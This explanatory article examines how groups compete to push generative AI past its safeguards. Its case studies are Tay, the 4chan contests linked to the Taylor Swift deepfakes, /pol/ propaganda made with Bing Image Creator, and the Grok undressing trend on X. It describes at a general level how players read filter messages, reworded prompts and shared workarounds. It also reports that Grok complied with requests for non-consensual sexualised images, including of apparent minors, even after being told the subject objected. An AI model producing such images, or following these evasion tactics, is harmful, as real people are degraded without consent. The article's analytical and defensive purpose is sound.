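# Social escalation games: how groups push generative AI past its limits

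## What a social escalation game is

A social escalation game is a repeated contest in which peers try to get a generative AI model to produce something more extreme than the last person managed, then share the result and how they got it. It can happen on a message board, in a group chat or in the replies under a public post. Participants may seek sexualised pictures of real people, racist remarks, weapon instructions, or just a sentence that the chatbot is supposed to refuse. The phrase is a working label, not an established term, and whether the pattern needs its own name is an open question.

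A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from existing text, images or audio and produces new material that follows them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, defines generative AI in much the same way. The user steers the model with a prompt, which can be a line of text, a photograph, or both. Companies use safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from producing prohibited output. They can train the model to refuse, and they can add filters that check the prompt before it reaches the model and the output before it reaches the user. The simplest checks use per-request evaluation, which judges one prompt and its output without considering earlier requests or other users. Conversation-level evaluation also considers the earlier turns, images and edits in the same conversation.

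A jailbreak is an input that someone writes to make a model produce output that its safeguards should prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user and works through ordinary queries. Anyone who can use the product can therefore try one without stealing passwords or altering code.

A threat model is a structured account of how a system could be harmed and what its defenders will do about it. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, reduces threat modeling to four questions in its *Threat Modeling Project*: what is the team building, how could it fail, how will the team respond, and was that response good enough? Working out how a system could fail usually requires a description of the attacker. NIST's description covers the attacker's goals, capabilities (such as sending queries or modifying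 the model) and knowledge of the system, but not the attacker's audience. Someone who wants a forbidden picture for private use and someone who wants to outdo a stranger on a message board can have the same capabilities and knowledge, and can type the same prompt.

### The loop

The game runs in five steps:

1. Someone sets a target or a dare.
2. Someone prompts the model.
3. Peers get to see the output, because the person posts it or because the platform displays it automatically.
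4. Peers react, with praise, mockery, a complaint that the result is too tame, or a request for the prompt.
5. The next person copies the attempt or raises it, and the loop returns to the second step.

The last two steps mainly distinguish a social escalation game from ordinary sharing. People often show each other what they made with AI, and even a gallery of shocking pictures isn't a social escalation game unless someone's next attempt depends on it.

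Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could add prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down, was closer to a shared library of prompts than to a social escalation game. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled the site's operator, Alex Albert, a computer science student who compared getting a blocked answer out of a chatbot to unlocking the next level of a game. The site had peers, reactions and copying. But visitors voted on how well a prompt worked, and a prompt can work very well without its output going any further than the previous prompt's.

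### Three forms

Recorded cases fall into three forms, and the safeguard plays a different part in each.

In a filter contest, participants compete to beat a safeguard. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) describes findings by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. Graphika found that users of the message board 4chan held daily competitions for weeks to get past the filters of popular image generators, and that the fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 came out of them. The filter in such a contest can't be too hard to beat, but it has to be hard enough that getting past it is worth showing off.

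In a public trend, the model mostly complies. The clearest example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which replies with an image when users call on it in a public thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making such an image once meant finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private and then distributing it elsewhere, whereas on X all of this is one public act. The second and third steps of the loop therefore merge, and onlookers see the wording of the request along with the result. To go further, a person mostly has to ask for more, and cleverness matters less.

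In a request forum, some users ask for images and others make them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where users request and share non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexualised images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. (The term also covers real photographs, but the concern here is synthetic images, which research papers also call NSII, SNCII or SNEACI.) A requester posts a photograph or a name and describes what they want. A producer with the software and skills may or may not make it. Most of the images and videos came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, where the developer can't monitor them. Producers often add a LoRA, a small file that adapts an image model, for example to reproduce one person's likeness. In this kind of forum there may be no safeguard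 left to bypass, so "jailbreak" is often the wrong word for what the producer does.

The request forum also fits the definition least well. A requester who wants a picture of a classmate is placing something like an order, not daring anyone. People in such a forum may push one another further or may only be waiting for their own requests to be filled, so each case needs its own evidence.

### The group and the lone attacker

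People usually compare a social escalation game with a lone-attacker jailbreak, in which one person without an audience tries to bypass a model's safeguards for their own purposes.

| | Lone-attacker jailbreak | Social escalation game |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A particular output that the attacker wants | An output that outdoes the last one in front of peers |
| Skill needed | The attacker must find a working method | One skilled member can be enough, since the rest can copy |
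| Number of attempts | As many as one person has time for | The sum over everyone who joins, with perhaps only a few each |
| What counts as success | The attacker can use the output | Peers praise the output, copy it or try to top it |
| After a block | The attacker rewords, switches to another model or gives up | Others try variants and pass on what works |
| Where the evidence lies | Mostly in one account's history | In the shared thread and across many accounts |

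These are simplified types, and many people fall between them. For example, someone who copies a prompt from a forum and tells nobody the result relies on the group's skill but has the lone attacker's motive.

The row on blocks probably matters most in practice. In 2023 OpenAI told Metz that it would warn, suspend or even ban a person who repeatedly entered prompts that broke its rules. That is a sensible response to one persistent attacker, but in a group, a ban removes one player and leaves the prompt in the thread for everyone else. A block may even add to the fun. Cristina López G., the Graphika analyst quoted in The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), said that the 4chan users saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". She was interpreting posts on a board where bravado is normal, so her comment shows how users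 talked about blocks, but not how many quietly gave up after meeting one.

Spreading attempts across a group also makes them harder for the company to detect. If fifty people each make four attempts at the same target, they make two hundred attempts together, but no single account looks busy. The company can detect the group through a cross-account signal, a pattern visible only when someone compares activity from several accounts, such as a shared prompt template or a common target. This requires a stateful monitor, a detection system that keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. The monitor has to keep that evidence across users, because each person's own history would contain only four unremarkable attempts.

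### Tay

An early precedent is Tay, an experimental chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within about sixteen hours because it had begun to post racist and sexist messages, including Holocaust denial.

Microsoft first described the trouble as a side effect of machine learning, in a statement that Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The next day Peter Lee, who spoke for the company's research arm, instead blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld noted that Lee did not say how the attack worked. Many observers pointed to a "repeat after me" function that made Tay echo whatever a user typed, but this cannot explain every offensive reply, since some answered ordinary questions.

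A group was certainly involved, but accounts differ on whether it was coordinated. The internet-culture site Know Your Meme records that at around 2 pm Eastern time on launch day someone posted about Tay on /pol/, 4chan's politics board, and that users almost at once began posting screenshots of their exchanges with the bot. The thread collected more than fifteen screenshots and 315 replies. A later retelling in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, says the 4chan post urged readers to flood the bot with bigoted language, and calls what followed a coordinated effort. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), whose author went through the /pol/ threads, concluded instead that users were trolling Tay enthusiastically but "essentially at random".

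These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "coordinated" can mean two things. It can mean that people agreed on a plan and a method, and there is little public evidence of that. It can also mean that people watched each other's results and kept going with those results in mind, and a thread full of screenshots is decent evidence of that. An escalation game needs only the second kind of coordination. By that standard, the Tay case shows the first four steps of the loop fairly well. The fifth is harder to establish, because it is hard to tell from screenshots whether each person was trying to top the one before. It is also unclear how many of the people who baited Tay came from 4chan, since its account was public and any Twitter user could see its posts and join in.

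Tay is a poor guide to later cases in one respect. NIST says that Tay updated itself in real time from its conversations, and lists it as the first real-world example of data poisoning, an attack that corrupts a model through the data it learns from. If Tay did learn this way, one user's abuse could change the responses the next user got, and the escalation took place partly inside the model. When a model does not learn from its users during conversations, any progress from one attempt to the next has to accumulate among the users, in the thread where they keep the prompts that worked.

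### A game, or many people at once?

The main objection is that there may be no game. If millions of people get the same new tool in the same week, with the same celebrities in the news, many will independently try the same bad idea. Their reasons will also differ. Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge*, written in 2023 when chatbots were new to most users, lists people who want to see what they can make a system do, people who hope to profit, people who want to spread misinformation, and people who cross the line by accident. On this view, "game" is only a name for a peak in individual misuse.

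If the misusers are independent, a safeguard that could stop each request would also stop the wave, and a company would gain little from studying the group. If they depend on each other, removing a thread, a template or one prolific member should reduce activity by more than the amount directly attributable to it.

The two views make different predictions, so data could separate them. Researchers could rate each output in a thread for severity, then shuffle the sequence many times. If the real sequence climbs no more steeply than the shuffled ones, users were not trying to outdo one another. Researchers could also look for shared wording, since independent people may well have the same idea but are unlikely to use the same odd phrase or make the same spelling mistake. A better test would compare people who saw an earlier output with similar people who did not. The best test would be a change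 that hides outputs from other users while leaving the model as it was. Players would lose their audience, while independent misusers would carry on much as before.

The limited evidence partly supports the idea that participants influence one another. Cui and colleagues found that requests on the 4chan board peaked when its most prolific producer opened new threads, and that active producers had started all five of the busiest threads. They conclude that visible producers drive demand. This is evidence against full independence, but a producer could attract requesters who don't influence one another. A producer might also choose to open a thread when the board is already busy. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make synthetic NCII, reports that contact with "educators", members who teach others, is associated with some users going on to create images themselves. This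 association could also arise because people who already want to learn seek out educators.

Both findings suggest that people in these groups affect what others do. Neither shows whether each output tends to be more extreme than the last, which is the defining feature of an escalation game. The large Grok study was not designed to test this either. Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations at random moments to estimate how common the abuse was, and a random sample will usually miss the earlier post that a user may have been trying to beat.

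## Contests to defeat image filters on 4chan

Escalation games are easier to look for on 4chan than on X because each attempt stays in the thread with earlier ones, so an outsider can often see what a user was answering. The best-known filter contest, a series of daily competitions that Graphika linked to the fake images of Taylor Swift in early 2024, took place on 4chan.

### How a round worked

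According to The New York Times, the instructions at the start of a round encouraged people in the thread to get round the safeguards of image generators and to share "tips and tricks to find new ways to bypass filters". They ended with "Good luck, be creative." The targets included OpenAI's DALL-E and two Microsoft products, Designer and Bing Image Creator. Both Microsoft products ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, but Microsoft added its own safeguards.

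Players then tried prompts. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), an investigation from three months earlier, describes two filters in Image Creator. One refused a prompt outright, apparently when it contained a listed word. The other withheld a picture after the software had started making it, if the filter classified the content as unsafe. Each filter produced a different message, so a player whose attempt failed could tell which one had blocked it and change the wording to suit.

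Players who got an image past the filters posted it in the thread. The New York Times found that several received compliments ("beautiful gen anon", where a "gen" is a generated image and "anon" is how 4chan's mostly nameless users address one another). Other users asked them for the wording of their prompts. One complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit when he wanted her naked. Such requests and complaints could turn image sharing into a contest, because the next player can start from a shared prompt and learn from a complaint how much further to go.

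The next round came the following day. Swift was one of many targets, and López G., the Graphika analyst, said many actresses, singers and politicians appeared more often. Bloomberg reported that users were still requesting Swift images on 30 January, after the White House had condemned them, and that at least one request was for violent imagery.

### From the board to X

According to Graphika, the first sexually explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the 4chan thread on 6 January 2024. Such images reached the messaging app Telegram on 17 January and X on 18 January, but didn't go viral on X until 24 January. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes reporters who had seen the same pictures a day earlier in a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women.

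The pictures may have spread less directly than those dates suggest. The New York Times also cites a report that a website for sexualised celebrity pictures posted them on 15 January, two days before Graphika's date for Telegram. NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* noted that the viral pictures carried the watermark of a long-running site of this type, perhaps the same one. The dates support 4chan as the probable starting point, but they don't show who copied the pictures from whom.

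Outlets also disagree about how many times people viewed the images on X:

- Thalen, in *Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift got 22 million views*, counted more than 22 million views of one user's post before X removed it.
- NBC News counted more than 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours for the images on one account, which X then suspended.
- The Verge, in a passage that Platformer quotes, counted more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts for a single post that stayed up for about 17 hours.
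- The Star's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) gives 47 million views for one image.

The figures probably differ partly because reporters read a rising counter at different hours, and they may also have looked at different posts. None of the figures is a count of people, and none includes the many copies that other accounts posted. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, found at least a couple of dozen distinct images, according to AP's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*. X eventually blocked all searches for Swift's name for several days.

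### What the companies said and changed

OpenAI denied that its tools had made the pictures. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that the denial covered ChatGPT and OpenAI's application programming interface, which lets other developers use its models, but did not mention Microsoft's products. When Bellingcat asked about misuse of Image Creator the previous October, OpenAI answered that Microsoft ran its own safety measures for DALL-E 3. The denial could therefore be accurate even if an OpenAI model inside a Microsoft product made the images.

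Suspicion fell mainly on Designer. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the viral images to 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members used Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft investigated and said it could not reproduce the pictures and had so far found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. It tightened its prompt filtering anyway, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reports, and 404 Media's reporters then confirmed that the known workarounds no longer worked. Before the change, those reporters had used Designer to make suggestive pictures of an actress. This is good evidence of a gap in the filter, but their pictures were much less explicit than the ones that went viral. Platformer nevertheless stated as fact that Designer had created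 the Swift images, and the Columbia Journalism Review reported the same, citing 404 Media.

On 30 January, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. He said he had found weaknesses in DALL-E 3's safeguards in early December and had urged OpenAI to withdraw the model. GeekWire published his account and the replies from Microsoft and OpenAI, which both said they had checked his technique and that it did not get past their safety systems.

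After Microsoft's change, some 4chan users said they had already found other ways around the restrictions on Bing and Designer, according to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*. Members of the Telegram channels were looking for other services to exploit. The 4chan users had reason to exaggerate, because the board rewards success, and no outlet seems to have tested their claims.

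### Sport or demand?

Graphika's view that the challenge itself drew these users is plausible because they had an easier option. 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* points out that people could already make such pictures with open-source software, and that large communities would gladly teach them how. Someone who runs that software privately doesn't have to get past a company's filter. Users who wanted only a sexual picture of a celebrity therefore had little reason to spend weeks rewording prompts for Designer.

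People competing to defeat a filter respond differently to a stricter one than ordinary users seeking sexual images. Someone who only wants the picture will see the stricter filter as an obstacle, and at some point will switch tools or give up. For a contestant, it makes the next success more impressive, so the same update can bring them back.

But people had practical reasons to use the commercial tools too. They were free and ran in a browser, whereas open-source software takes some setting up and a decent computer. They were also better. In Bellingcat's tests, rival generators, including the open-source Stable Diffusion, struggled with complicated scenes that DALL-E 3 could draw. *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026) reports that 4chan users later turned to models on their own machines, partly because mainstream companies had tightened their moderation. This fits ordinary demand for the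 pictures, since people who cared only about beating filters would have had little reason to leave. Most likely some users wanted the pictures, as the man who complained about the swimsuit evidently did, some wanted to beat the filters, and some wanted both.

The evidence for a game also comes from fewer independent sources than the headlines suggest, because The New York Times, Bloomberg and CBS News all reported the same Graphika analysis. *Abusing Athletes*, which says that daily challenges "gamified" the production of these images, repeats Graphika's own earlier finding. 404 Media had separately reported that the 4chan thread contained instructions for Designer, which is evidence that users shared methods but not that they competed daily. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, found requests framed as a "challenge" and heavy praise for image makers in a separate set of 7,616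 4chan posts, though these date from two years later.

The news reports also don't give the number of participants, the number of pictures they posted, or the share of those pictures that answered a challenge. They don't mention any scoring either. The New York Times compares the thread to hunts for election fraud in 2022, in which online groups awarded points or honorary titles for supposed evidence, but the only reported prizes on 4chan were compliments. The quoted instructions are strong evidence that somebody set up a game, and the replies show that at least some people played it. It is unknown how much of the abuse the game caused. Nobody has published a dated sequence of the pictures, so it is also unknown whether they became more extreme from one round to the next.

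### Hateful images on the politics board

A few months before the Swift images, users of /pol/, the 4chan board where people had traded screenshots of Tay, used the same Microsoft software for political purposes. Microsoft opened DALL-E 3 to all Bing users on 3 October 2023. Within two days, 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* had reported on a thread that invited people to make "propaganda for fun" and gave them three instructions: make, edit, share. A visual guide told them to caption the pictures and post them on mainstream social media.

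The threads, often titled "Memetic Warfare General", grew quickly. Bellingcat searched 4plebs, an archive of 4chan posts, and counted 254 posts on /pol/ that linked to Image Creator in roughly the first week of October. Media Matters' *4chan users are generating images with Nazi imagery and other “propaganda”* (2023) later counted more than 300 such posts since the launch. The threads containing them had at least 100,000 replies in total, including replies without images. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that users had pasted the same tutorial into 4chan boards at least 500 times.

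These contests had much of the loop. The opening posts set a task, warned that certain words would get people temporarily locked out, and linked to a document of tips for avoiding Bing's blocks. *A Deadly Trifecta* (Mishra, 2024) describes users who exchanged feedback and praise and could rework any picture that inspired them. When moderators removed an offensive picture, users generated and posted a new version.

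The standard for a good result was different, though. The visual guide included a page of "good vs. bad AI memes", whose author wanted pictures to be funny, provocative, easy to understand and "redpilling", far-right slang for winning people over. By that standard, a milder picture could beat a more shocking one if it spread further. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, found that 43 antisemitic images from the campaign drew a combined 2.2 million views on X between 5 October and 16 November 2023, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Ideology was a large part of what /pol/ users made with these tools. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025), a case study of AI-generated images on the board, found that 70% conveyed strong far-right views.

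The filter was mostly a nuisance to these users. In one document that Media Matters found in the threads, the writer hoped to collect enough pictures to make such memes "on our own machines without relying on Bing", which suggests that getting past Bing's filter was not the appeal. Microsoft told Bellingcat that it was adding guardrails and filters, yet users kept posting links to the generator for weeks. The filters may not have bothered them much. Bellingcat's tests produced explicit Nazi symbols more consistently in Image Creator than in three rival generators.

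The evidence for this campaign is broader than for the Swift contest, because several outlets and researchers examined the threads separately and anyone can repeat a count from a public archive. It shows organised, cumulative work on hateful images. It shows escalation less clearly, since the organisers asked for persuasive pictures and never required each one to go further than the last.

A smaller episode on /pol/ was called a game but fits the definition even less. In February 2024 a writer for the satirical site The Babylon Bee announced a "new game" on X, which was to get Google's Gemini to draw a white man. *‘It’s Over! White People are Finished’* (Bowes, 2024) describes how someone shared the post on /pol/, where users replied with screenshots of their own attempts. The episode had a dare, an audience and plenty of copying, but the players asked for harmless pictures, such as a Swedish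 couple or medieval clergy, and treated each failure as proof that Google was biased against white people. Gemini's pictures stayed as tame as the first, and the extreme material was in the users' replies, which included a call for pogroms.

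## Escalation on a public feed: Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posts its pictures directly on X, which xAI also owns, whereas 4chan players had to post theirs themselves before anyone could react. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users had Grok post millions of sexualised pictures, many of them altered photographs of women who had not agreed to this. Researchers could measure this case far better than the 4chan contests, but it is harder to call a contest because Grok often complied with plain requests, so many users had no refusal to overcome.

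### A reply under a stranger's photo

On X, a user can ask Grok to edit a woman's photograph by mentioning it in one short reply to her post. Grok publishes the edited image beneath that post, where she, her friends and her followers can see it.

According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day, she saw from her notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. She assumed the bot would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X.

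People already routinely called on Grok under other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every use of the bot, including harmless questions. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

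Not every abuser welcomed the audience. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes a Telegram user who complained that people using Grok under girls' posts would "destroy grok fakes" and who wanted the activity kept to private groups. The user evidently cared about the pictures and saw public attention as a threat to their supply.

### From a few requests to millions of images

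Something similar had happened on X before. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* cites a May 2025 report showing that Grok was answering requests to remove women's clothes and posting the results publicly. Grok then began to decline such requests. In August xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group The Midas Project told Reuters that campaigners warned that month that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

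The winter wave started slowly. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X and found that Grok fulfilled the first recent request on 17 December 2025. Requests increased on 27 December, when one user went from post to post asking Grok to show women in less clothing, and by 30 December there were hundreds. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) traces the trend to adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not consented. Copyleaks, which sells software that detects AI images, based this account on browsing, so it may have missed earlier examples.

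On 29 December, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

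PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) credits Musk with starting the trend, but hundreds of requests came before his posts. He may well have made it much bigger, but the editing feature was only two days old at the time, and the image counts can't separate his influence from the effect of the new feature. He treated the trend as a joke for some time. Reuters noted that on 2 January he was still answering bikini edits of famous people with laughing emojis.

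X then restricted Grok in two stages. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, with several governments already investigating, it announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives some idea of the effect. Verified users accounted for 22% of image generations before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, fell from about half in the last week of December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of the fall came before, or just as, X announced the second restriction. X may have tightened its filters before announcing the change, users may have been tiring of the joke, or paying users may have asked for different things.

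The restrictions had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the rules did not cover Grok's own app and website. The Quint found that some subscribers were still making pictures of undressed people on X on 23 January. In a test reported in Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a reporter told Grok that the man in a photo was a shy colleague who would not want a bikini picture of himself. Grok made one anyway, and continued after the reporter said the colleague was crying. Months after xAI promised to crack down, WIRED found sexualised fakes of famous women among the public creations of Grok's image generator, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

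### From swimwear to degradation

At first, most users asked for swimwear, as skimpy as they could get. Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in another seven. One user escalated their own request without help from anyone else. After getting a flesh-coloured two-piece, they asked for a smaller and more transparent one, and Grok did not appear to respond.

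Within a week, reporters were describing much nastier material. Indicator reported that Grok had added a bikini to an image of the corpse of a woman killed by an immigration agent in Minneapolis on 7 January. Grok had also accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor, and had engaged with requests for scenes that suggested physical assault. Futurism, which calls the swastika bikinis a "subtrend", dates reports of them to 7 January.

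Some requests sought to humiliate people in non-sexual ways. *Grok'd*, by the research group CIR, covers about 1,640 abusive requests collected from a single hour on 7 January. Nearly all the requests about women were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men. The sexual requests about men often included ridicule, and other requests about men asked for racial or ethnic caricatures. A costume performer who had survived cancer told Bloomberg that one user had asked Grok to make her bald, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*.

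Extreme material was there early on, so these reports don't establish a steady escalation. Bouchaud's collection, which ended on 1 January, already contained Nazi and Islamic State propaganda. It also contained a thread in which users asked for edits of a teenager's picture, ranging from mockery to explicit sexual imagery, and Grok complied with every request Bouchaud lists. When output grows fourteenfold, rare kinds of abuse also become easier to find, even if their share stays the same. The range of reported abuse widened in January, but we don't know whether the typical request became more extreme, because none of the counts measured severity from day to day.

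Some apparent escalation may have been evasion. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) describes users who named odd materials instead of garments after X began blocking more direct wording. Naming a strange new material could be an attempt to outdo the last person or to get around a word filter, and an onlooker can't easily tell which.

Protest could make things worse. When Yukari objected on X, copycats asked Grok for even more explicit pictures of her, and an influencer who spoke to Bloomberg had the same experience. In these cases the victim's reaction, rather than that of peers, seems to have set off the next round.

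### Counting the images

Three widely quoted counts cover the peak of the trend. Conger and colleagues, in The New York Times, took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analysed 24 hours of images from Grok's account. Bouchaud's smaller study, which used Google's Gemini model to label 20,000 images, covers a slightly earlier period.

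| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of 4.6 million, or about 3 million |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
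| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of a 20,000-image sample |

The Times' 41% and the Center's 65% differ at least partly because they rest on different definitions. The Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure. The Center counted everyone, and treated an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Bouchaud's numbers help to explain the difference. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in that sample, so about 43% of all its images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the Times' figure.

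Oh's hourly number is harder to fit in. The Star also reports her calculation that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If both figures describe the same images, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, yet the Times' total works out at more than 20,000 an hour on average. Oh probably saw only part of the stream, in which case her 6,700 is an undercount. Her comparison with other sites is striking even so: the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour. (Indicator gave the 6,700 as a total for the whole day, apparently by mistake.)

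None of these counts measured consent. The Center's definition would include Musk's picture of himself and the images adult performers got by asking Grok to undress their own photos. Indicator noted that by 9 January such performers seemed to be behind a sizable part of the visible feed. Not all of the three million sexualised images were therefore NCII, although the number of victims' complaints and Bouchaud's figures on replies suggest that a great many were.

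The Center's best-known number, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, rests on 101 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. It gives the total number of images as 4.6 million, but the published estimates imply a slightly higher unrounded total of about 4.62 million:

- Share of the sample: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%
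- Estimate for X: 0.505% × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so chance in the sampling makes a large difference. The standard error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 0.05 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 0.41% to 0.60%, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the estimate to one image of a child every 41 seconds. Given the sampling error, the rate could be anywhere from one every 34 seconds to one every 50. The 65% figure doesn't have this problem, because it rests on 12,995 images and its sampling error is under one percentage point.

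Misclassification is probably a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error. Somebody had to decide which people looked like children, and some teenagers look like adults and some adults look like teenagers. If reviewers wrongly put one in a thousand of the other images into this category, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, and correcting them would lower the estimate by a fifth. Correcting for children mistaken for adults would raise it. The Decoder's table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, which is compatible with a Center spokesperson calling the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

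Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of young-looking girls and women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size, less than a third of the Center's count. This doesn't refute the Center's figure, because Bouchaud's study used a narrower category and mostly covered the days before the peak, but it suggests that the true number depends heavily on how researchers define the category. The Center also found that 29% of the sampled images of children were still on X on 15 January.

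### What was left after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, when both restrictions were in force. They had asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2025, and X had declined. So they set up ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times of day and save the latest conversations, usually about twenty per visit. They collected just over 2 million conversations containing 5.9 million posts. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041.

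The AI model Qwen3.5 reviewed the text and pictures in all 50,041 conversations and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One researcher then reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those leaves 1,469, or 2.94%. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a request is only a rough guide to consent, since people can lie about who is in a photo and can have permission to edit someone else's.

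In a check on 200 conversations, the model missed very few real cases but raised many false alarms, so the human review mattered. Using one reviewer spared other people from looking at the material, but it made the final count depend on one person's idea of what is intimate. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits and rose above 6% once.

The 3% is a share of conversations in which Grok made an image. It excludes requests that Grok refused, so it can't show how often the safeguards worked.

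Users relied mostly on edits to existing photos. Fontana and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,526 conversations into types, and a conversation could belong to several:

| Type of edit | Share of abusive conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| Sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Clothing removed or nudity increased | 42.2% |
| Specific costume | 28.4% |
| Visual effects, props or extra people | 25.5% |
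| Pose or viewing angle | 20.2% |
| Material or transparency | 14.7% |
| Enlarged body parts | 10.3% |
| Changes to the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| Facial features | 5.1% |

Three quarters of the conversations involved at least two types of edit, and the median was three. Changes to clothing and exposure tended to occur together, while costumes, props and transparent materials formed a separate cluster. Many of these edits would look innocent on their own, because shortening a hem or turning someone round is a normal request for an image editor.

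Swimwear ranks surprisingly low in the table, since bikinis had defined the trend in January. X had by then promised to block bikini pictures of real people, so users may have moved to costumes and other edits that still worked. But the categories overlap, and a bikini could also count as a sexualised outfit.

Fontana and colleagues call this pattern "incremental", but their records can't show whether people were daring one another on, since each contains only a user's request, Grok's reply and, where available, some earlier context. In a few records a user does escalate, including one where the user was unhappy with Grok's previous picture and asked for a more sexual pose. But "incremental" also covers an edit in which one user, acting alone, asks for three changes at once.

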